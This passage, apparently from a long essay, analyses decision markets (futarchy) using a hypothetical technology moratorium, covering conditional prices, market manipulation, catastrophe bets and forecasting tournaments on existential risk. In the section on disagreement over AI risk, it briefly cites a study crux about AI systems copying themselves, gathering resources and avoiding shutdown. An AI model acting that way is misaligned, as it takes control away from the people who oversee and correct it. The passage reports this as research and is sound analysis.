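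Representatives could cheat by writing a policy into the measure, for instance by adding a huge bonus whenever a ban is in force. Hanson would have courts strike out such terms, and he notes that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. But he also allows the measure to count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, and some people sincerely think this way about forbidding research or gambling with strangers' lives. Courts would have to distinguish terms that express these convictions from terms meant to fix the result.

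### How a conditional contract works

Suppose the agencies score welfare from 0 to 100, and a contract pays $1 for each point. A trader buys a "restrict" contract for $52. If the legislature restricts the technology and welfare is 60, the trader receives $60 and gains $8. If the legislature allows the technology, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the $52. The trader therefore needs to consider only the cases in which the legislature restricts the technology, and the price estimates average welfare in those cases. An "allow" contract works the same way, as would a "license" contract.

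Traders would normally lose the interest they could have earned on money held in a contract that takes years to settle. Hanson suggests paying them in something that keeps up with other investments, such as shares in a stock index fund.

A proposal becomes law if the market's estimate of welfare is clearly higher with it than without it. Hanson adds a veto in case the representatives defined welfare badly. Another market estimates the proposal's effect on welfare as the representatives will define it in the future, perhaps a year later, and a clearly bad estimate blocks the proposal. For example, anyone who noticed that the measure left out deaths abroad could bet that the representatives would correct it.

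One of Hanson's illustrative rules defines "clearly" using the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. The price difference between the two policies must be at least twice the spread in each market, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Suppose "restrict" trades at 55 and "allow" at 50. This 5-point difference is enough if the spreads are 2 points, but if they are 3 points, the existing law stands.

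The outcome of a close or thinly traded contest therefore depends on which policy was already in force. Hanson is not worried about markets that fail to exist, because at worst the status quo would continue. That is less reassuring when a dangerous technology is legal until a market clearly recommends a ban, since continuing the status quo could be catastrophic.

### Paying for a market with few traders

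Hanson argues that a market with power over important policies cannot stay thinly traded, because interested parties will spend money to move the price and speculators will trade against them. But if only a few toxicologists understand a question about the moratorium, they might find nobody to trade with.

Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule deals with this by providing an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts trades on either side. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule works like a normal market maker when many people trade. When hardly anyone does, it becomes a scoring rule, a formula that pays a single forecaster for accuracy.

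The program keeps a running total, which *LOPMM* (2026) gives as

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

Here qᵢ is the number of contracts sold on outcome i, each of which pays $1 if that outcome happens. The operator chooses b. A trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets, so the prices add to 1.

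Suppose the legislature sets b at $100,000 and opens a market on whether five years under a ban will pass without a catastrophe, with "yes" and "no" both priced at 50 cents. A toxicologist who thinks "yes" has an 80% chance buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes about 138,600 contracts and costs her about $91,600. She gains about $47,000 if there is no catastrophe and loses the $91,600 if there is one. If 80% is the correct probability, she gains about $19,300 on average, which the legislature pays for her information.

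The operator loses b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final price to the opening price of the outcome that happens. No price can exceed 1, so if the market opens with n equally priced outcomes, the operator can lose at most b × ln n. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the same limit. With two outcomes and b at $100,000, the maximum loss is about $69,300. A decision market needs a market maker for each policy, but the exchange cancels the trades on every policy except the one adopted, so the legislature pays for only one. A larger b would reward experts more and make the price harder to move, but it would raise the maximum loss in proportion.

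The logarithmic version is also the only one in which a bet on one event, given a second, leaves the probability of the second unchanged, according to *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007). This is useful for conditional bets because someone who bets on deaths under a ban does not change the market's estimate of whether there will be a ban.

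### What a conditional price measures

Even an active market with honest traders can give a misleading answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that evidence of danger exists. The officials deciding whether to restrict the technology can see this evidence, but traders cannot. The table gives national welfare in each case and how often the officials restrict the technology.

| | Welfare if restricted | Welfare if allowed | How often officials restrict |
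|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | 40 | 20 | 90% |
| No evidence of danger | 70 | 80 | 10% |
| Average over both | 55 | 50 | 50% |

Restriction is the better policy on average, by 55 to 50. But a "restrict" contract settles only if the officials restrict, and 90% of the time they do so because they have seen evidence of danger. The contract is therefore worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43. An "allow" contract is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 74, because the officials mostly allow the technology when it is safe. A legislature that treated the difference in prices as the effect of restricting would conclude that a restriction leaves the country 31 points worse off, when on average it leaves the country 5 points better off.

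The traders are not making a mistake, since anyone who paid 55 for a "restrict" contract would lose 12 on average whenever it settled. The prices correctly predict welfare after each decision, but they don't separate the effect of the decision from what it reveals about the circumstances. Similarly, a high death rate among hospital patients reflects how ill the patients were as well as the effect of the hospitals.

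*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Anders_H, makes the same point with an example in which the decision has no effect on the outcome. In the example, North Korea may launch a nuclear attack on the United States, and Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. The attack happens in two of seven equally likely states of the world, whoever wins, so the true risk is 2/7 under either president. But Clinton wins in three of the states, one of which contains an attack, while Bush wins in four, one of which contains an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 conditional on Clinton winning and 1/4 conditional on Bush winning, so voters who relied on these probabilities would choose Bush to reduce a risk that their choice could not affect.

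In theory, traders could remove the distortion by betting on the hidden factor separately. In the moratorium case, four markets would estimate welfare under each policy with and without the evidence, giving 40, 20, 70 and 80. A fifth would estimate the chance that the evidence exists, and the legislature could then calculate expected welfare of 55 and 50 for the two policies. Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations for each policy. Traders would also have to agree on which factors matter, and the exchange could settle these bets only if someone eventually revealed the evidence.

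### A fundamental flaw or a minor one

Hanson and his critics agree that conditional prices can go wrong in this way. His original paper gives an example under the heading "Correlation Is Not Causation". If a company's directors know more than the traders who bet on whether it should keep its chief executive, the traders' prices can favour keeping someone the company would be better off without.

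The blogger Dynomight and Hanson disagree about whether a well-designed market can show what each choice would cause. Dynomight argues that cancelling one of the two markets distorts how people should bid, so prices do not show these effects. He credits Anders_H in 2015 and Abram Demski in 2017 with essentially the same point. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias appears only when new information may come out after traders set prices and before someone makes a decision that depends on it. He thinks real institutions can usually avoid this sequence of events.

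Hanson's remedies are to let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, to announce the time of the decision just before making it, to make some decisions at random, and to include waiting as an option. His original paper adds that prices could determine the decision instead of only informing it. Some of these remedies help more than others in the moratorium case.

Announcing the time of the decision would do little by itself. It would stop new evidence from arriving between the last trades and the decision, but the officials would still have evidence that traders lack. Letting the officials trade would help much more. If they had seen evidence of danger, they would push "restrict" towards 40 and "allow" towards 20. If they had seen none, "restrict" would move towards 70 and "allow" towards 80. In both cases, the better policy would have the higher price. But an official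 who holds a bet and also makes the decision has a financial interest in the result, and voters may not accept this. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has worked with prediction markets for 25 years, lists suspected insider trading on military operations among their recent scandals.

The legislature could instead commit to following the prices. If nobody who trades has seen the evidence, the decision carries no information about it, and the prices become 55 and 50. Anders_H accepts that a binding commitment gives the right answer in theory, but notes that the legislature would have to judge the result by a single measure. The commitment removes the bias from the officials' private knowledge, but it also keeps that knowledge out of the decision, as the average results show.

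| How the decision is made | Price of "restrict" | Price of "allow" | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use their evidence | 43 | 74 | 58.5 |
| Officials ignore their evidence and follow the prices above | 43 | 74 | 50 |
| Prices decide, and no trader has the evidence | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Prices decide, and traders have the evidence | 40 or 70 | 20 or 80 | 60 |

Officials who have the evidence but sometimes err do better here than an unbiased market without it. Letting market prices decide is an improvement only if traders also have that evidence.

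### When prices make the decision

Binding the legislature to the prices does not remove the bias if new information can still arrive during trading. Hanson describes Dynomight's example of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. Whichever coin has the higher price at the close gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Everyone learns which side coin B lands on 24 hours before the close. When Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, traders bid coin B far above coin A, although it was less likely to land heads. They knew that if coin B turned out to always land tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

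The final prices in that experiment were correct because the truth about coin B came out before the market closed. In a harder version, each day there is an equal chance that the market closes immediately or that the truth comes out. Hanson agrees that the price of coin B can then stay well above 59 cents until the decision. If traders expect coin B to win whenever the market closes early, its contract is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. The market would therefore choose coin B over an ordinary coin with up to a 74% chance of heads. This mistake could lower the chance of heads by as much as 15 percentage points, which seems substantial.

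The moratorium could go wrong in the same way, even if nobody hides anything from the traders. Suppose prices control the decision and a safety study will show whether the technology is dangerous, but there is a 50% chance that the legislature has to act before the study appears. Traders know that if the study comes first, prices will favour restricting a dangerous technology and allowing a safe one. If they expect an early decision to allow the technology, an "allow" contract is worth (0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 80) ÷ 0.75 = 60. A "restrict" contract settles only if the study finds danger, so it is worth 40. Because "allow" has the higher price, an early decision will allow the technology, although restricting it would be better by 55 to 50.

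Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each time the legislature could act, with waiting as one of the options. Restricting now is worth 55, allowing now is worth 50, and waiting for the study is worth 60 (the average of 40 and 80), minus any harm from the delay. This works if the legislature can schedule its decisions, but it helps less in an emergency or when laboratories can go ahead during the wait.

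A more recent criticism is that futarchy is "parasitic" on what it governs and would produce the bias even without a study or secretive officials. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly lower welfare. If traders believe that a market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong, "approve" contracts become bets on a strong economy, and their price rises, which helps the bull win approval. Traders would have a reason to sustain this belief, because someone with private news about the economy could put all their money into the contract likely to settle instead of splitting it between two. They would profit from their news while the public paid for the bull. Similarly, traders who see a ban as a sign of danger would bid less for contracts on the ban, even if it would make people safer.

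The mathematical model behind this argument assumes that approval goes along with good times, without deriving this from how people trade. Everyone can see the prices just before the market closes, and if those prices reflect what traders know, traders learn nothing more from the decision. Suppose "allow" is about to win at 74, but on all the available information it is worth 50 and "restrict" is worth 55. A trader can sell "allow" at 74 and gain if it wins. She can also buy "restrict" at 43 and keep bidding until its price passes that of "allow". The belief that approval goes along with good times can survive only if important information is still entering the prices at the end, or if nobody has enough money and time to correct them. Since people trade partly because they know different things, some of the bias will probably remain, though a short trading window would reduce it.

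The correction could also fail because the exchange cancels bets on a rejected policy and refunds the money. Suppose "restrict" stands at 43 and "allow" at 50. A trader who can raise "restrict" only to 48 gets her money back and earns nothing for being right. A laboratory that wants permission can keep selling "restrict" contracts below their value, and if "restrict" is rejected, those sales are cancelled too and the laboratory loses no money. Hanson concedes that people gain little by supporting unlikely proposals, and he suggests trying such proposals on a smaller scale first. He also argues that manipulators attract informed traders who profit at their expense, and he cites laboratory experiments in which manipulation did not make prices less accurate. But those traders profit only if their bets settle, which the manipulator may be able to prevent.

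Even a trader with no stake in the policy can profit by lying. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls futarchy "inherently susceptible" to a manipulation named after the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. Suppose contracts pay if there is no catastrophe, the legislature will pick the policy with the higher price, and b is $100,000. The prices imply an 80% chance of safety with a restriction and 50% without one. The last trader knows that the true figures are 81% and 75%. If she corrects both prices, the restriction wins and she earns about $32 on average from the one-point correction to its price. If she instead pushes the restriction's price down to 70% and raises the other to 75%, the legislature allows the technology. The exchange then cancels her false trade because the restriction was rejected, and she earns about $13,000 on average from her accurate one. She earns more when the legislature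 picks the more dangerous policy because that policy's price was further from the true figure.

### Letting chance make some decisions

The trader in that example can profit from lying because she can be certain that her false bet will never settle. Choosing at random removes that certainty, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the computer scientist Yiling Chen and her colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market gives every trader a strict incentive to be honest if and only if the decision is made this way.

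The probabilities need not be equal. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the rule can give options with good forecasts a high probability, and so almost always pick the best one. The exchange then divides each payoff by the probability of the policy that was chosen. If the legislature allows the technology with probability 0.05, the exchange must multiply gains and losses on "allow" contracts by 20. A $1,000 gain becomes $20,000, which the trader receives one time in 20, so it is still worth $1,000 on average. The chance of each policy no longer affects what a trader expects to earn from an honest forecast. The lying trader would still gain $13,000 on average on "allow" whatever she did about "restrict", but pushing "restrict" down to 70% would now lose her about $3,100 on average.

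The same lottery would solve the problem of the hidden evidence, provided that its choice between the policies doesn't depend on that evidence. The prices would then be 55 for "restrict" and 50 for the alternative. A small lottery without adjusted payoffs would not be enough. If officials left 10% of their decisions to a coin toss, and bets on the chosen policy always settled, the prices would move only from 43 and 74 to about 44 and 72. Officials would have to leave more than 86% of their decisions to the coin before "restrict" had the higher price.

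Another design settles bets only when the lottery makes the decision and refunds them otherwise. The prices are unbiased if everyone trades honestly, but manipulation becomes cheap. Suppose a lottery makes 1% of the decisions, and legislators follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A laboratory that props up the "allow" price gets permission from legislators about 79% of the time, but its "allow" bets settle only when the lottery picks "allow", which happens 0.5% of the time. If the laboratory would otherwise have no chance of permission, it could risk about 158 times what the permission is worth and still break even on average.

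Multiplying payoffs by 200 would make the laboratory's expected loss realistic again, but honest traders would also need enough money to cover 200-fold losses. They might manage this by buying tickets that pay only if the lottery picks the policy they have bet on. A ticket that pays $1 in 0.5% of cases should cost about half a cent, so traders could use the tickets as cheap collateral for large bets. Someone would still have to sell the tickets and be able to pay out on them.

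For a dangerous technology, the larger problem is that the legislature must sometimes permit it at random. Suppose the market puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if the technology is permitted and 1% if it is banned. A 5% chance of permission gives a total risk of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%, so the legislature would more than triple the risk under a ban to get honest forecasts. It could cut the chance of permission to 1 in 10,000, but it would then have to multiply payoffs by 10,000, which would raise the market maker's greatest possible loss from about $69,300 to $693 million.

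A legislature seems unlikely to go through with the draw. If the lottery selected "allow" after the market had forecast a disaster, lawmakers would have strong reason to cancel the result, and the public would probably demand that they did. Traders would expect this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* points out that traders don't need to know the exact odds, but they must trust that every option has a real chance of being chosen. They would trust this least for the policy that looks most disastrous, so the incentive to forecast honestly would fail in the case where the legislature most needs it.

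A lottery could impose restrictions more safely than it could lift them. If bets on "restrict" settled only when a lottery imposed the restriction, the price of "restrict" would be 55. But officials would still choose when to allow the technology, so the price of "allow" would stay at 74 and comparing the two prices would be no fairer than before. Lotteries are easier to defend for many small, reversible decisions, such as which low-risk experiments to license, than for a legislature's one-time decision on whether to release something irreversible.

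Sealed forecasts may avoid the need for a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge* proposes a system for judging who is creditworthy in which people report their beliefs simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports. Because none of them can be sure which decision will follow, under certain technical conditions they do best by reporting honestly, even though the decision is not random. A panel of safety experts could work this way, but it would lose the open price that lets traders learn from one another. And if everyone already expected a ban, a report on what would happen without one would again have almost no consequences for the person who made it.

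### Decision markets in use

Much of the evidence for Hanson's proposal comes from markets that only forecast events. His paper reports that betting markets beat major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of printer sales in 6 cases out of 8. These results show that markets can combine scattered information well, but they do not test conditional prices, because nobody used the markets to choose a president or a sales figure.

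Some markets have come closer. In 1996, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets could bet on each party's share of the presidential vote depending on whom the other party nominated. The prices indicated that another Republican would have won a larger share than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee. A party might want such advice, but no one can check it, because the Republicans nominated Dole. It may also be biased in the way critics describe, since a party that nominated an outsider would probably have done so after learning something good about him.

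In the mid-2000s, Ford employees traded on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that high prices were roughly accurate, but low and middling prices were much too optimistic. Managers' choices could explain this, because they would be more likely to test a feature if they knew something good about it. Refunds could also explain it. Ford apparently never showed some of the features to customers, and it may have refunded those bets instead of paying zero. Traders who expected refunds had little reason to push a bad feature's price down. The data can't show which explanation is right, but either is a warning for decision markets.

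*Information Markets*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes paying people who bet on a rejected policy the market price from just before the agency dropped it, instead of refunding them. The article argues that clever design can prevent manipulation. Paying the market price would reward people who spotted a bad policy early. But their payment would depend on what other traders believed and not on what the policy did, so they could earn as much from a shared mistake as from a correct forecast.

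Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he wrote that organizations willing to try them had been hard to find because their decision-making is usually quite political. He added that some trials had begun in the last few years. Blockchain projects have been among the most willing to try decision markets. Many are decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members hold digital tokens and normally vote on how to spend shared funds. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) published an early discussion of futarchy as a way to govern DAOs.

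MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023, uses futarchy for its own decisions and helps other projects raise money under similar rules. For each proposal, it opens one market that counts if the proposal passes and another that counts if it fails. If the price is higher in the first market, the system carries out the proposal automatically (BTC-ECHO, *Der META-Token im Investment-Check*). The price of the organization's own token serves as the measure of welfare.

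Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* lists several proposals that passed. One set the two founders' salaries at $90,000 a year and granted them 2% of the token supply for each $1 billion increase in the tokens' total market value, up to 10%. Another authorized payments of at least $23,000 a month to a development company. A third approved hiring Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the supply over two years, which gives him a small financial interest in the project's success.

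BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, reports that market decisions have required projects to liquidate their funds and destroy tokens against their founders' wishes. This is probably the most important result so far for the moratorium, because it suggests that an organization can bind its leaders to a market's decision. Judging whether the decisions were good would require comparing them with similar decisions made in another way. BTC-ECHO also says that manipulation is harder than it looks because distorting prices takes a lot of capital. That is a reason to expect some resistance to manipulation, but it is not a test, and a laboratory with billions at stake could afford to spend far more than most token holders.

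The token price also makes MetaDAO an easy case. Holders mostly share the goal of a higher price, and they can check it at any moment. Even a pointless gesture of confidence serves that goal if it raises the price, so a bias towards such gestures may do holders little harm. A legislature would have to wait years to learn whether a moratorium had improved national welfare, and a gesture of confidence would not make a dangerous technology safer.

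People can also tamper with public measures. Servan-Schreiber reports that scandals around ordinary prediction markets have included manipulated temperature readings. Hanson suggests having several agencies measure welfare independently and using the median figure, which would be much harder to corrupt than a single temperature reading.

Even in small organizations, someone has to set the terms of a futarchy decision. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may decide its exact form and the values built into it, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. For the moratorium, whoever writes the proposals decides whether traders can consider a licence as an alternative to a ban, and whoever drafts the measure of outcomes decides how to weigh a patient's cure against a neighbour's death.

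## Why bets on catastrophe are hard to read

Suppose the legislature sets aside its measure of welfare and opens a market on whether the technology, if allowed, will kill more than a million people within five years. Ana, Ben and Carla could all agree afterwards on the answer. But the price could still differ from the probability traders assign to the catastrophe, because the contract pays in money and a catastrophe changes what money is worth.

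### What a dollar is worth afterwards

A contract pays $1 if the catastrophe happens, and a trader thinks the chance of this is p. Let m be the worth to her of a dollar after a catastrophe, and k the worth of a dollar without one. If she buys at price q, she gains 1 − q dollars after a catastrophe and loses q dollars otherwise. She breaks even when p × m × (1 − q) equals (1 − p) × k × q, so the most she will pay is

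price = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·k).

When m and k are equal, the price is p. They are roughly equal for a bet on an election, since a dollar buys about as much whoever wins.

Survivors of a disaster that destroys homes and jobs may need money badly. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them as it would be without the disaster, and the chance of disaster is 10%, a bet that pays $1 if it happens has a price of 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 cents. If the disaster would kill everyone, the payout is worth nothing, so the price is 0 whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

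These distortions could change the decision on the moratorium. Carla would allow the technology if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%. If traders agree with her that the chance is 5%, but a dollar is worth three times as much after a catastrophe, the contract trades at about 14 cents. A legislature that shared Carla's values and read the price as a probability would ban a technology it would have allowed had it known the traders' actual estimate.

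It could correct the price if it knew m and k, but nobody has good estimates of them. A price of 25 cents fits a 10% probability of catastrophe if a promised dollar is worth three times as much in a catastrophe as without one. It fits a 40% probability if the promised dollar is worth half as much, perhaps because the exchange may not survive to pay. Ranking the policies is easier, because if m and k are the same with and without a ban, the policy with the higher chance of catastrophe also has the higher price. As usual with conditional contracts, though, a difference in price may not show what the ban would cause. Prices can't rank policies by their risk of extinction, because every price is zero.

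Hanson has suggested selling tickets to refuges, or shelters from the disaster. A ticket keeps its value when money does not, because it offers a chance of survival. But its price doesn't reveal how likely a buyer thinks the disaster is. Someone who pays $1,000 might see a 1% chance of needing the ticket and value it at $100,000 in that case, or see a 0.1% chance and value it at $1 million. A sudden rise in ticket prices after a laboratory got its permit would be more informative than their level. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, an online essay, accepts that refuge tickets and more robust markets might get around the problem of collecting a bet when everyone is dead, but it objects to all such schemes because a rational person who bets on the disaster makes money only if it happens.

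### Long waits and quiet years

Rare disasters disrupt the process by which markets are supposed to improve, in which good forecasters grow richer and bad ones drop out. If the true risk of a disaster is 1% a year and the market prices it at 0.5%, traders who bet that the risk is higher are right, but they still lose their stake in 99 years out of 100. Each loss leaves them with less money to move the price.

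A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence of who is right. The chance of going thirty years without one is 74% if the risk is 1% a year, and 97% if it is 0.1%. It would take about 250 years without a disaster to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower risk estimate.

The record may also be biased. In 2010, a group of astronomers and philosophers including Bostrom argued that people may underestimate some existential risks because only survivors can look back at the evidence. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong post, applies this argument to markets on events that are correlated with extinction. Suppose a certain kind of crisis escalates 10% of the time, and half of the escalations leave nobody alive. Only about 5% of the crises that people survive to record will have escalated. Philosophers dispute how people should reason from their own survival,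 but the market price would be too low in any case, because bets never settle if everyone dies. That halves the average worth of a dollar after an escalation, so the formula also gives a price of about 5 cents.

Very small probabilities are also hard to display. In a market that pays $1, prices run from about 1 cent to 99 cents, as the philosopher Dan Weijers (2020) explains in *“Just wrong”, “disgusting”, “grotesque”*. Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and would support a ban if she thought it was 1%. With a one-cent minimum, she could not tell from the price which of those two figures other traders believed.

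Interest also distorts the prices of contracts that run for decades. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 30 years is worth about 31 cents today, so a buyer who sees a 10% chance of a payout then should offer only about 3 cents. Interest can also keep a price too high. If a 30-year catastrophe contract trades at 10 cents, a sceptic who is certain that the catastrophe will not happen has to tie up 90 cents to win a dollar. That returns about 0.35% a year, so she would do better to buy a bond. The price could therefore stay at 10 cents even if most people thought it should be 1 cent.

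Paying traders in shares of an index fund, as Hanson suggests, avoids the lost interest but makes the payout depend on the stock market. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to traders after a disaster, and shares have lost four-fifths of their price. A share is then worth 0.6 times as much to them as before. Traders who put the chance of disaster at 10% would price a contract that pays one dollar at 25 cents, but one that pays one share at about 6% of a share.

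### Bets on earlier warnings

One way round these problems is to bet on smaller, earlier events. The legislature could open a market on whether a laboratory accident will kill at least ten people in the next two years. Traders would be paid soon, in money that had kept its value, and such accidents might happen often enough to show who forecasts them well.

The legislature would then need to know how often a small accident leads to a large one. Suppose the market puts the chance of a warning accident at 20%, everyone accepts this, and everyone expects a catastrophe only after a warning. Ana thinks one warning accident in 200 would end in catastrophe, and Ben thinks one in four would, so they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 5%. These are the same estimates they began with, because the market covered only the chance of a warning accident, on which they already agreed.

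Some dangers may also give no warning. A laboratory that knew its permit depended on the accident count would have a reason to hide accidents. Warning markets are most useful where people already understand how a small failure can become a large one, as engineers do with many industrial plants, and much less useful for a technology with no accident record.

### Loans that only survivors repay

Another approach is to pay the worried side first. Ana gives Ben money now, and Ben promises to pay her $1,000 in five years if there has been no catastrophe. At 4% interest, a guaranteed $1,000 in five years is worth about $822 today. Ana thinks Ben will almost certainly have to pay, so she would give up to $821 for his promise. Ben thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, so he would accept anything above $781, and both expect to gain at any sum in between.

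This bet still works if humanity goes extinct, because Ben has already received the money, though he benefits only if he spends it before then. He also has little reason to cause the catastrophe. A comment in *AGI and the EMH*, a LessWrong discussion of whether markets expect advanced AI, suggests that someone who expects it soon could profit by borrowing.

Ben would pay at most about 5.1% interest a year on the loan, when the going rate is 4%. A lender who saw a 5% chance of Ben going bankrupt would charge about the same rate, so an outsider could not tell whether the rate reflected the risk of the world ending or the risk of Ben going bankrupt. Ben could remove the doubt by offering his house as security, but then only people with property could bet.

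### Reading risk from interest rates

If a great many people thought like Ben, their borrowing would push up interest rates across the economy. Observers could then look for signs of danger in the bond market, which is far larger than any prediction market.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, work this out for AI advanced enough to transform the economy. If people expect to be much richer, they want to borrow against their future income. If they expect to die, they have little reason to save. Either way, lenders have to offer savers more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. A common textbook formula puts the two effects together:

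r = ρ + δ + σ·g.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1, g is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3%. It rises to 4% if δ is 1%, or to 11% if g is 10% instead.

In an earlier version of their paper, from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that either financial markets were pooling information well and transformative AI was unlikely within those decades, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. We can't tell from the rates alone which explanation is correct, and the figures are now more than three years old.

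Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This seems right, and it weakens the link between growth and borrowing. If progress brings cures for diseases, people may want to save to afford them. Other critics doubt that people who feared extinction would spend freely, since it makes more sense to plan for the case in which they survive. Low rates could also hide a mixture of beliefs, with some investors expecting explosive growth and others a long stagnation. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* suggests that traders may neglect the subject because they see no way to profit from it, in which case the price doesn't reflect any judgement about it.

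The method would be even less useful for deciding on the moratorium. Rates could rise because investors expected the technology to kill people or because they expected it to make them rich, and the legislature would need to know which. A moderate risk would also barely change rates. Even if Ben is right that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in the next five years, and that catastrophe would mean extinction, the formula adds only about 0.17 percentage points to the yearly rate on a 30-year loan. Ordinary news about inflation or government debt could easily hide that. Low long-term rates are some evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth soon, but very weak evidence that a technology is safe.

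### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the difficulties with money, because organizers ask people for probabilities and reward the most accurate, so nobody needs to find a trading partner or tie up savings. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

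Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Organizers put forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's typical answer. If everyone in the other group is trying hard to find the truth from the same evidence, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the truth too.

That condition may not hold. Suppose Ben believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% because he knows of a flaw in the safeguards, but he expects the other group to answer 0.5%. He earns most by reporting 0.5%, so the organizers never hear about the flaw. The rule also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. For example, the physicists who left one lithium isotope out of their Castle Bravo calculations would have predicted one another's wrong answers very well.

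The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions) and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they were rewarded for persuading one another with good arguments.

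The institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives the median answers for the period up to 2100.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups argued for months, read each other's reasons and had incentives to be accurate, but their estimates barely converged and still differed by a factor of eight on AI. This is a reason to doubt that evidence and discussion will settle disputes about facts. The superforecasters' skill was better tested, but only on short-range questions. The experts knew more about the subject, though people who already fear a technology may be more likely to study it.

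The institute's smaller follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They tried to find the cruxes, meaning questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Neither group moved much, and at the end the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

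One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about 1 percentage point. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, including through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

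The study shows that a dispute like this can persist among informed people who are trying to resolve it. But it had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common such disputes are. If a panel split this way over the legislature's technology, the ordinary average of the two medians would be about 10%, just above Carla's break-even point, while the geometric average would be about 1.7%.

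A five-year moratorium might allow time for events to resolve the cruxes, but on these figures, its supporters should not expect the answers to lead the two sides to agree.

### A trader who could cause the harm

A contract that rewards people for foreseeing a disaster also rewards anyone who can cause it. Suppose the legislature's automated market maker opens with the chance of an accident at 1%, and b is $100,000 as before. Someone who bought "yes" contracts until the price neared $1 would win up to about $460,000 if the accident happened. This payment is meant for people such as a toxicologist who discovers a danger, but a technician who created the danger could collect it too.

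Few people would destroy civilization for $460,000 they might never spend, but a laboratory employee might be tempted to cause an accident that killed ten strangers. The danger of sabotage is therefore greatest in the warning markets that were meant to solve the problem of extinction.

People planning an attack could also use a market to hide it. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal by the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), warns that they could buy "no" contracts to draw attention away from the target. With the same market maker, attackers who pushed the apparent chance of an attack from 5% to 1% would lose about $161,000 if the attack took place. Other traders might push the price back, but only if they had reason to doubt it.

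### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known attempt to set up betting on political violence ended before anyone could trade. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted new ways to understand threats, so it funded a trial of the Policy Analysis Market, which drew on Hanson's work. The market was meant to gather information from people around the world who might know something useful but would never take it to an intelligence service.

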